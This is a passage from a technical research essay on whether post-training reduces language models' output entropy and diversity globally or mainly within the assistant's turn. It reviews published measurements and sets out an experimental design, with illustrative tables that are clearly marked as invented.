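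But raising a token's score in every context doesn't lower entropy in every context. If training makes "Certainly" more likely in the middle of a newspaper article, where it had almost no probability, entropy rises slightly there. Some contexts are also so different that training on one would barely affect the other in this way. The lowest similarity between contexts in the Qwen model was 0.04. The average similarity between a chat answer and a web page would be more informative, but Tomihari doesn't report it separately.

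### Branching factor and paths in the base model

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), the latest version of the branching factor paper, reports that alignment reduces the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 over the whole answer. The drop from about 12 to 1.2 mentioned earlier is an example from the beginning of answers. Earlier versions of the paper presented a nearly tenfold drop as the general result. A factor of 2 to 5 is a loss of 0.7 to 1.6 nats of entropy per token, and a factor of ten is a loss of 2.3.

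Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3, using exam questions, news, stories, writing under constraints, and prompts made of random characters. The gap was largest for random characters, where a base model's branching factor was up to about ten times that of its aligned version. Post-training data is unlikely to contain many such prompts, so the loss of variety seems to extend well beyond the subjects in that data. However, the tests used the aligned models' chat templates, so these figures all describe the assistant's turn.

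The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the point of replacement and then fell again. They conclude that a model's output becomes less varied as it conditions on its own text, with or without alignment, and that alignment lowers the branching factor and makes its early fall steeper.

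G. and Lindsey, by contrast, found that the entropy of base Llama-3.1-70B stayed roughly flat as it continued web text at a temperature of 1, and fell only at lower temperatures. Sampling settings may explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues also used a temperature of 1, but they cut off the least likely tokens, which keeps surprising tokens out of the text much as a low temperature does. The cutoff may therefore have caused some of the narrowing they saw in base models.

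Unexpected input can widen a model's choices again. In a small simulation of agentic work, Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partial plan, then a message about what had happened. Messages that spoiled the plan raised the branching factor of the next step compared with messages that all was going as expected. Random noise raised it too. Both effects were smaller in more heavily aligned models. An agent could therefore become less certain when it reads a surprising result, although the test covered only a single exchange.

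Yang and colleagues argue that base models already contain predictable paths, and that alignment lowers entropy by steering models onto these paths with stock words such as "Sure". To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word, which they call nudging. Most of the nudges came early, and the base model's branching factor fell.

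If a few words are enough to lower entropy, post-training need not have changed much else in the model, which would favour the context-dependent view. But the smaller model supplied words where the base model was least certain, so some of the fall in entropy could come from removing those choices rather than from the effect of the supplied words on the rest of the answer. A better test would supply only an opening such as "Sure" and leave every later word to the base model.

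The comparison of the same answers in three formats also shows that steering can't be the whole explanation. It gave base and post-trained Llama identical text, including the openings, but only the post-trained model was distinctly more certain on its own answers. If post-training had changed only how an answer begins, the two models should have made nearly the same predictions after the same opening.

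### Surprise and the next prediction

G. and Lindsey looked for a mechanism that works from one token to the next. They took a fixed context in which a model had entropy $H$, added one token with surprise $S$, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. By repeating this with likely and unlikely tokens, they could isolate the effect of the added token. The results roughly followed a straight line:

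$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + b$$

The fraction on the right is the excess surprise. It averages zero when the model draws tokens from its own full distribution, because average surprise then equals entropy. The slope $a$ is how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and the intercept $b$ is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

The fitted line had a similar slope in three cases: post-trained Llama-3.1-70B at the start of chat answers, the same model on web text without a template, and its base version on web text. The intercept was close to zero for both models on web text, but strongly negative for the post-trained model in chat.

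The next table illustrates this with invented values. The slope is 0.3 in both contexts, the intercept is 0 on web text and −0.5 in chat, and the entropy before the added token is 1 nat.

| Surprise of the added token | Next entropy on web text | Next entropy in chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 1 nat | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 nats | 1.60 | 1.10 |

A token with a typical level of surprise halves the model's entropy in chat but doesn't change it on web text. In chat, even a very surprising token barely raises entropy.

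The chat line can't describe a whole answer, because if entropy halved after every ordinary token, it would fall from 1 nat to about a thousandth of a nat in ten tokens. G. and Lindsey made the chat measurements at the end of the prompt, so the added token was the first of the answer. That position is unusual because a model may have several ways to begin an explanation of earthquakes, but once it has written "Earth", the next token is often obvious. The negative intercept may come from the start of an answer rather than from chat in general. G. and Lindsey also didn't fit the line for the base model with a chat template, so we don't know how much of the intercept post-training added. Measurements a hundred tokens into an answer, and on the base model in the same position, would settle both points.

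The similar reactions on web text favour the context-dependent view, but they don't rule out a general loss. The equation describes relative changes, so a model whose entropy and surprise were both half as large everywhere would follow the same line.

The slope may also help explain how a post-trained model could be more certain on its own answers without recognising them. Another model's answer will often contain words to which a very confident model gave low probability, and each one raises its entropy. A base model has a similar slope but spreads its probability more widely, so the average surprisal of an assistant's answer may be no higher than the base model's entropy, whichever assistant wrote it.

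G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training could start a cascade in which the model becomes more confident in the assistant's turn, its text then contains more unsurprising tokens, and these make it more confident still. But by their own equation, tokens sampled from the full distribution have an average surprisal equal to the distribution's entropy, however confident the model is. The cascade therefore needs another cause, such as a negative intercept that persists through the answer or a sampling temperature below 1.

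### Steering the internal representation of surprise

G. and Lindsey then tested whether surprise causes the change in entropy. They grouped Llama's internal activations by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. They then steered the model by adding to its activations as it ran. Steering towards the high-surprise average raised output entropy, and steering towards the low-surprise average lowered it. This worked whether the averages came from the post-trained model's own answers or from the base model.

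The activations also track the entropy of the next prediction, but this representation seems to have little effect on that entropy. Moving the steering target across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. The two steering tests used different layers and strengths, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large.

Since the base model's averages worked too, post-training seems to have kept an existing mechanism. This is some evidence against the idea that it rebuilt how the model handles uncertainty everywhere. However, steering accounts for the slope of the line but not the intercept, which is where chat and web text differ. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the representation of surprise affects entropy, or what else contributes.

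The paper's evidence on how far post-training rearranged these representations is less consistent. The averages for each quantity form an ordered curve inside the network. The curves for the post-trained model's own answers point in different directions from the base model's, but it is unclear whether they keep the same shape. On a scale where 1 means the same shape, the similarities are 0.2 to 0.5 in the main text but at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities in an appendix. If the appendix is right, chat answers use the same kind of representation in a different part of the activation space, which could help keep changes in chat from spreading to web text.

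### The beginning of the answer

Yang and colleagues' tenfold drop suggests that alignment narrows the first few tokens most. Tomihari trained a version of Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, after SFT, and found that the entropy of the first token fell steadily. It averaged 1.5 nats after one round on only the high-reward training data, and 2.4 after a round on the low-reward data. Tomihari takes this to mean that most of the fall comes from growing confidence on high-reward data. But the comparison has no starting values for the two groups, so the first token may already have been more predictable for the high-reward prompts. Tomihari also didn't compare the first token with later ones.

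Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compared earlier and later parts of an answer using a number puzzle called Countdown. The model has to combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li could count the solutions a model never finds. They define coverage as the share of valid solutions that appear in 320 attempts.

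| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before RL | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| After 50 steps of PPO | 5.1% | 0.34 |
| After 275 steps of PPO | 28.5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after 25 steps of GRPO | 12.1% | 0.47 |
| After 450 steps of GRPO | 42.9% | 0.27 |

In both runs, the model became more accurate but found fewer of the possible solutions. In the PPO run, this drop in coverage is relative to step 50, not to the untrained model, which rarely produced an answer in the right format and so had slightly lower coverage than the final model. Coverage also fell from 0.56 to 0.29 on the 58 problems that the model could solve at both step 50 and step 275.

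This loss occurs among correct solutions, even though the optimum under equal rewards would have kept them in their original proportions. Zhou and Li attribute it to how the algorithms learn from samples. A model can learn only from the openings it tries, so if an opening does badly early on, the model tries it less and has fewer chances to learn that it works.

To locate the loss, they fed the models valid solutions written by the program and split each one at the first arithmetic operator. Between steps 25 and 275 of PPO, surprise rose by 4.50 nats per token before the split and by 0.28 after it. On average, a token's probability therefore fell by a factor of about 90 before the split and about 1.3 after it. In the GRPO run, the increases in surprise were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token. Surprise on supplied text is not the same as entropy, but these figures show that training changed the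 model's predictions far more at the opening than afterwards.

Zhou and Li also supplied an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and checked whether the model found a valid solution that began that way. At step 275, supplying the opening raised the rate from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. This kind of help should benefit any model, and at step 50 it raised the rate by a similar factor, from 0.9 to 11.3 percent. Zhou and Li take the increase at step 275 as evidence that the lost solutions are still available, but better evidence comes from 28 kinds of opening that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. Given these openings, the later model completed 53 percent of the solutions, about as many as the earlier model (48 percent).

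Asking the later model for a different method raised coverage by only 0.014. Blending some of its later layers with their weights from step 50 raised coverage from 0.11 to 0.15 without lowering accuracy. In this case, the tendency to choose certain openings was in the weights, but the model could still carry out the other solutions.

This kind of narrowing fits the context-dependent view better, because it mainly affects how the model starts an answer and largely leaves its later predictions unchanged. Countdown is an extreme case, though, because only about 6 to 10 tokens follow the opening and the models trained only on this puzzle. Zhou and Li found the same pattern on ordinary mathematics problems in Qwen2.5 models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30 percent at 7 billion parameters and by 41 percent at 14 billion.

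The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was an exception. The entropy of its first calculation was 1.19 nats after SFT, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RLVR, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make the first calculation much less varied. These figures don't include the base model, and SFT may already have reduced the variety.

Two studies together suggest that a model can also have low token entropy and still begin a problem in many ways, although they used different models and tasks. In Yang and colleagues' tests on exam questions, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning had a lower branching factor than ordinary aligned models, even when answers were cut to the same length. In Zhou and Li's tests, a model of this kind had one of the highest first-calculation entropies, 1.24 nats, compared with 1.06 for the Qwen base model.

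Like the choice of topic, the opening of an answer determines much of what follows but probably accounts for only a small part of the lost entropy. Suppose alignment removes 2.3 nats from each of the first five tokens of a 300-token answer and 0.7 nats from each of the others. The first five tokens then account for 11.5 of the 218 nats lost, or about 5 percent.

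## How to tell the two views apart by measurement

G. and Lindsey's grid is the closest thing to a decisive experiment. It compares a base model and its post-trained version on the same answers in three formats. But humans wrote none of those answers, and G. and Lindsey's comparison with web text doesn't include a base model. A complete experiment would test both versions of one model on every combination of format (the assistant's turn, the user's turn or no template), author of the text and persona.

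The authors should include both versions of the model. "The model's own text" means different things for the two versions, because they write differently. If both read answers by the base model, by the post-trained model, by another company's assistant and by people, every comparison between them is on identical text. With three formats, four authors and three personas, that makes 36 contexts. (Where there is no template, a sentence at the top of the text can set the persona.)

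The people should answer the same questions as the models so that subject and genre don't change along with the author. Genre alone has a large effect on predictability; *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that poems are significantly harder to predict than Wikipedia or ordinary web text. Human explanations of earthquakes and vaccines would fill the gap in G. and Lindsey's grid. Web pages are still worth including as a separate condition because they are the least like an assistant's answer, which makes them the hardest test for the global-loss view.

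### Subtracting one fall from the other

The quantity of interest is the fall in entropy from base to post-trained inside the assistant role, minus the same fall outside it:

$$D = \big[H_{base}(in) - H_{post}(in)\big] - \big[H_{base}(out) - H_{post}(out)\big]$$

Economists call this a difference in differences. Including the base model removes any difference the contexts already had before post-training, such as web pages being harder to predict than explanations. The numbers here are invented and are in nats per token.

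| Case | Assistant's turn, base to post-trained | Fall | Plain text, base to post-trained | Fall | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated loss | 1.5 to 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 to 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| General loss | 1.5 to 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 to 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1.5 to 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 to 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

$D$ isn't enough by itself, because it is also zero if post-training changed nothing. And falls of 1.6 in the assistant role and 0.6 on plain text give the same $D$, 1.0, as falls of 1.1 and 0.1. The fall on plain text measures the loss outside the assistant role, and $D$ measures how much larger the loss is inside it. In the mixed case, where variety falls everywhere but falls more in the assistant role, both are well above zero.

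If the plain text is a web page, $D$ combines the effects of role and authorship. Separating them takes four falls, again invented:

| Format | Post-trained model's own text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turn | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| No template | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In this example, the difference between the model's own text inside the template and a person's text outside it is 1.0. Removing the template first accounts for 0.5, and then changing the author accounts for the other 0.5. Changing the author first accounts for 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the template. The two orders differ by 0.2 because the effects reinforce each other, which a study that changed only one factor would miss.

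### What each view predicts, and what is already known

A recent paper, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, is relevant to the contexts that G. and Lindsey left out. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR on mathematics problems and tracked its entropy on the prompts as well as on its own answers. Entropy on the prompts fell and then levelled off. It fell more on competition problems, which resemble the training data, than on the general instructions in IFEval.

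The model didn't write those prompts, so at least some of the loss spread beyond its own text. This is probably the best direct evidence of such spread, and it counts against a strict version of the context-dependent view. But the study gives entropy on the prompts only as a ratio to its starting value, so we can't subtract the fall in nats from the fall on the model's answers. These ratios are also for a model specialised for mathematics, and the training was reinforcement learning alone. (The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as well, to check whether its findings held beyond that model.)

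For fiction, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models in 22 combinations of model family and dataset. The models' surprisal on their own continuations fell significantly after tuning in 18 of them. It rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, which neither view predicts. The gap between surprisal on human writing and on the model's own writing widened in 18 to 20 combinations. This could happen if tuning made a model's predictions more certain only on its own text, or if it made them more certain everywhere and they were often wrong on human text. Measuring the entropy of the predictions on the human stories would distinguish these two explanations.

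In this table, a "full" fall is as large as the one on the model's own text in the assistant's turn.

| What the model reads | Global-loss view | Context-dependent view | Published entropy measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, assistant's turn | Full | Full | Both versions, G. and Lindsey |
| Another model's text, assistant's turn | Full | Smaller | Both versions, G. and Lindsey |
| Human text, assistant's turn | Full | Smaller | None found |
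| Own text, user's turn or no template | Full | Smaller | Both versions, G. and Lindsey |
| Another model's text, user's turn or no template | Full | Little or none | Both versions, G. and Lindsey |
| Human text, user's turn | Full | Little or none | Ratios for prompts only, Jin and colleagues |
| Web pages, no template | Full | Little or none | Post-trained version only, G. and Lindsey |
| Own text as a pirate, assistant's turn | Full | Slightly smaller | Both versions, G. and Lindsey |

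The two views differ most about human text outside the assistant's turn, where the measurements are weakest. The prediction for the model's own text outside that turn also depends on the training stage, because in Olmo 3 the effect on the model's own text spread beyond the assistant's turn only at DPO. The experiment should therefore use a model with public checkpoints for every stage.

Jin and colleagues added a bonus for high entropy to the training objective in some runs, and it helped maintain entropy on the prompts as well as the answers. Researchers could also use this bonus to test whether drops in entropy in different contexts are linked. They could train several copies of one model with different bonuses and plot each copy's drop in entropy on web pages against its drop in the assistant's turn. The points should lie near a line with a slope of 1 if post-training narrows the model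 everywhere, but the line should be nearly flat if the narrowing is limited to the assistant role.

### Writing the texts, then reading them

The experiment can measure entropy both in free writing and on fixed text by having each version of the model write answers at a temperature of 1, then having both versions read all the answers.

Let $T_b$ be the base model's answers and $T_p$ the post-trained model's. The gap between the two models as they write then splits into two parts:

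$$H_{base}(T_b) - H_{post}(T_p) = \big[H_{base}(T_b) - H_{post}(T_b)\big] + \big[H_{post}(T_b) - H_{post}(T_p)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model on the same text, and the second is the effect of changing the text for the post-trained model. Suppose the base model has 1.5 nats on its own answers, and the post-trained model has 0.4 nats on its own answers and 0.9 on the base model's. The total gap is 1.1 nats, of which 0.6 (1.5 − 0.9) comes from the model and 0.5 (0.9 − 0.4) from the text. The branching factors that Yang and colleagues report for base and aligned models give only the total.

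### Prompting the base model fairly

The chat template may make a base model's output erratic, but Yang and colleagues gave plain text only to the base model, so their comparison changes both the format and the model.

It is safest to test the base and post-trained models with the official template, with plain words such as "User" and "Assistant", and with no markers. Yun and colleagues found that the template lowers a post-trained model's token entropy, especially early in the answer. Taking the same measurement on the base model would show how much of this drop happens in any document laid out as a conversation. If $D$ has the same sign with the official template and with plain words, the choice of markers hardly matters.

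Researchers often put worked examples in the base model's prompt so that it attempts the task. These examples can also lower or raise the model's entropy. Yang and colleagues found that a longer list of banned words raised the branching factor on one task, although they had expected fuller prompts to make models more certain. The base and aligned models should therefore get the same examples.

The plain web page avoids most of these difficulties, because neither model needs an instruction to read it.

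### Temperature and cutoffs

Entropy should be calculated from the model's whole distribution at a temperature of 1, because a cutoff that drops unlikely tokens can hide a real loss of variety. Suppose a base model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among a thousand others, while its post-trained version gives the first token 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 in the same way. The true entropies are 1.02 and 0.13 nats. A cutoff at 90 percent keeps only the first token in both cases, so both entropies are measured as zero.

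Keeping a fixed number of tokens is a milder cutoff, but it can still affect the results. Cheng and colleagues computed entropy from the 100 most likely tokens, then repeated the analysis with 5,000. Their main conclusion held, but the slope relating entropy to variety of meaning went from nearly 3 times steeper in post-trained models than in base models to 3.7 times.

Another shortcut is to estimate entropy from the surprise of the sampled tokens instead of summing over the whole distribution. Yang and colleagues warn that this underestimates entropy when there are few samples, and their estimates for one Llama model kept rising as the number of samples increased from 4 to 64. The estimate is correct when averaged over many repetitions, but rare tokens contribute much of the entropy, and most small samples miss them. The shortcut is unnecessary on fixed text, because a single pass through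 the model gives the full distribution at every token.

### Length and quality

*Large language models and the entropy of English* also found that, as models see more of a text, a growing share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable. Comparing the end of a long answer with the beginning of a short web page would therefore show a gap in entropy even in a model with no post-training. The passages should be equally long, with entropy reported by position. Yang and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared reasoning models with ordinary aligned ones.

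Length also affects scores for whole answers. Truncating every answer to the same length is one fix, but it can cut off the ending of a story, where much of the variety may be. Scoring both the full answers and equal-length openings would show whether the result depends on truncation.

Quality matters most for the base model, whose output is sometimes unrelated to the task or repeats a phrase until it reaches the length limit. Karouzos and colleagues handled this by scoring correct answers separately on tasks that a program can check. For stories and opinions, people or a judge model would have to decide which answers are acceptable, preferably without penalising unusual ones.

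After this filtering, the two models will usually have different numbers of answers left. Most counts of distinct answers grow with the number of answers, so each comparison should use sets of equal size. Even then, small sets hide some of the loss of variety. A model that chooses evenly among 100 topics has a topic entropy of 4.6 nats, but the entropy measured from 50 answers can't exceed 3.9. The same limit has almost no effect on the measured entropy of a model that chooses among three topics.

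### Memorized text

If the human passages are famous, both models may have memorized them. The base model's entropy might then be 0.05 nats and the post-trained model's 0.03. Post-training can't lower entropy by more than 0.05 nats on these passages, so the drop will be small even if post-training has made the model much less varied in general. Memorized passages therefore bias the experiment towards the context-dependent view.

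The best protection against prior exposure is to use text written after both models' training data ends. For one of their tasks, Yang and colleagues used news articles from January to July 2024, because the Llama models' training data ended in late 2023. They also checked all their tasks with Min-K%, a score based on the probability of a passage's least likely tokens. A high score suggests that the model was trained on the passage. The score had no consistent relation to the branching factor, so prior exposure probably doesn't explain their results. Their check covered only their own texts, so a new experiment should repeat it on the texts it uses.

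### Absolute and proportional falls

Suppose entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 nats in the assistant's turn and from 2.0 to 1.6 nats on web pages. Both fall by 0.4 nats, so $D$ is zero and the global-loss view appears to be right. But the assistant's turn has lost 80 percent of its entropy and the web pages only 20 percent, which fits the context-dependent view.

Percentage losses don't settle the question, because they depend on the unit. Any fall of 0.4 nats reduces the branching factor, or effective number of next tokens, by a third, so the losses in this example are equal as percentages of the branching factor. Researchers should report the percentage falls in both entropy and branching factor, and say beforehand which they will use to decide between the two views.

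A better solution is to make the global-loss view more specific. For example, we could find the temperature at which the base model's entropy in the assistant's turn matches the post-trained model's, then apply that temperature to the base model on web pages. This gives the entropy we would expect on those pages if post-training had sharpened the model uniformly. If the post-trained model's entropy there is much higher, the sharpening wasn't uniform. Janus's early experiments suggest that post-training does more than lower the temperature, so this is a benchmark and not a realistic model of training.

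### How many prompts and models

An experiment with 20 questions can produce many thousands of tokens. Treating every token as independent evidence would make the results look far more certain than they are, because the tokens all come from the same 20 questions.

The standard error of the average $D$ over $P$ prompts with $S$ samples each is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{PS}}$$

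where $\sigma_P$ is the spread of the true $D$ between prompts and $\sigma_S$ the spread between samples for one prompt. If both are 0.5 nats, 20 prompts with 50 samples each give a standard error of 0.11. Two hundred prompts with 5 samples each require the same thousand samples and give 0.04. More prompts are nearly always the better use of computing time. The prompts should also include stories, advice, code and contested questions, with a separate $D$ for each type.

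Results from one model may not apply to another, even in the same family. On a story task, Yang and colleagues found that SFT reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42 percent and DPO by about 21 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 15 percent and DPO by 26 percent.

### Entropy and diversity in the same contexts

Researchers should measure both token entropy and the variety of whole continuations in every context. Jin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between entropy and n-gram diversity while training one model. Yang and colleagues compared branching factor with distinct n-grams across several models and tasks, and found correlations that were strongly positive, strongly negative or absent. Entropy may therefore track changes in diversity fairly well within one training run, but it can't substitute for a diversity measure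 when comparing different models.

To measure diversity on fixed text, we can cut each passage short, have the model write sixteen continuations in the same format, and score how much they differ in wording and meaning. The continuations should be short, perhaps a sentence, because the model soon starts continuing its own words rather than the passage. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) did something similar with Reddit dialogues and found that base models' continuations varied more in both wording and meaning than those of their instruction-tuned counterparts. This is evidence of lost diversity outside the assistant role only if the instruction-tuned models continued the dialogues as plain text, because a reply written inside a chat template would be an assistant turn.

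Measuring variety in the user's turn needs a different method. Shekkizhar and colleagues opened a new user turn and had the model fill it, and Naous and colleagues simulated each task ten times to see how much the conversations varied. Combining these methods, and running them on a base model as well for comparison, would show whether a post-trained model can write varied messages as the user.

The experiment should report the variety within each persona separately from the variety that comes from switching between personas. Suppose the base model's answers have 1.8 nats of topic entropy within a persona and 0.6 from switching, and the post-trained model's have 0.4 and 1.2. Total topic entropy falls by a third, from 2.4 to 1.6 nats, but a person talking to one character would notice the 78 percent fall within that persona.

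### The cheapest missing measurements

Much of this measurement requires no new training and little new software. G. and Lindsey, Yun and colleagues, and Karouzos and colleagues have published their code, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 are public.

The most useful single measurement to add is the entropy of the base version of Llama-3.1-70B on the C4 pages where the post-trained version had a median entropy of 1.74 nats. *Large language models and the entropy of English* already measures entropy on C4 at different context lengths, but its four models come from different families, so it has no base model paired with its own post-trained version. The next most useful addition would be to have both versions of Llama read human answers to G. and Lindsey's 20 questions in all three formats, which would fill the missing human row of the grid.
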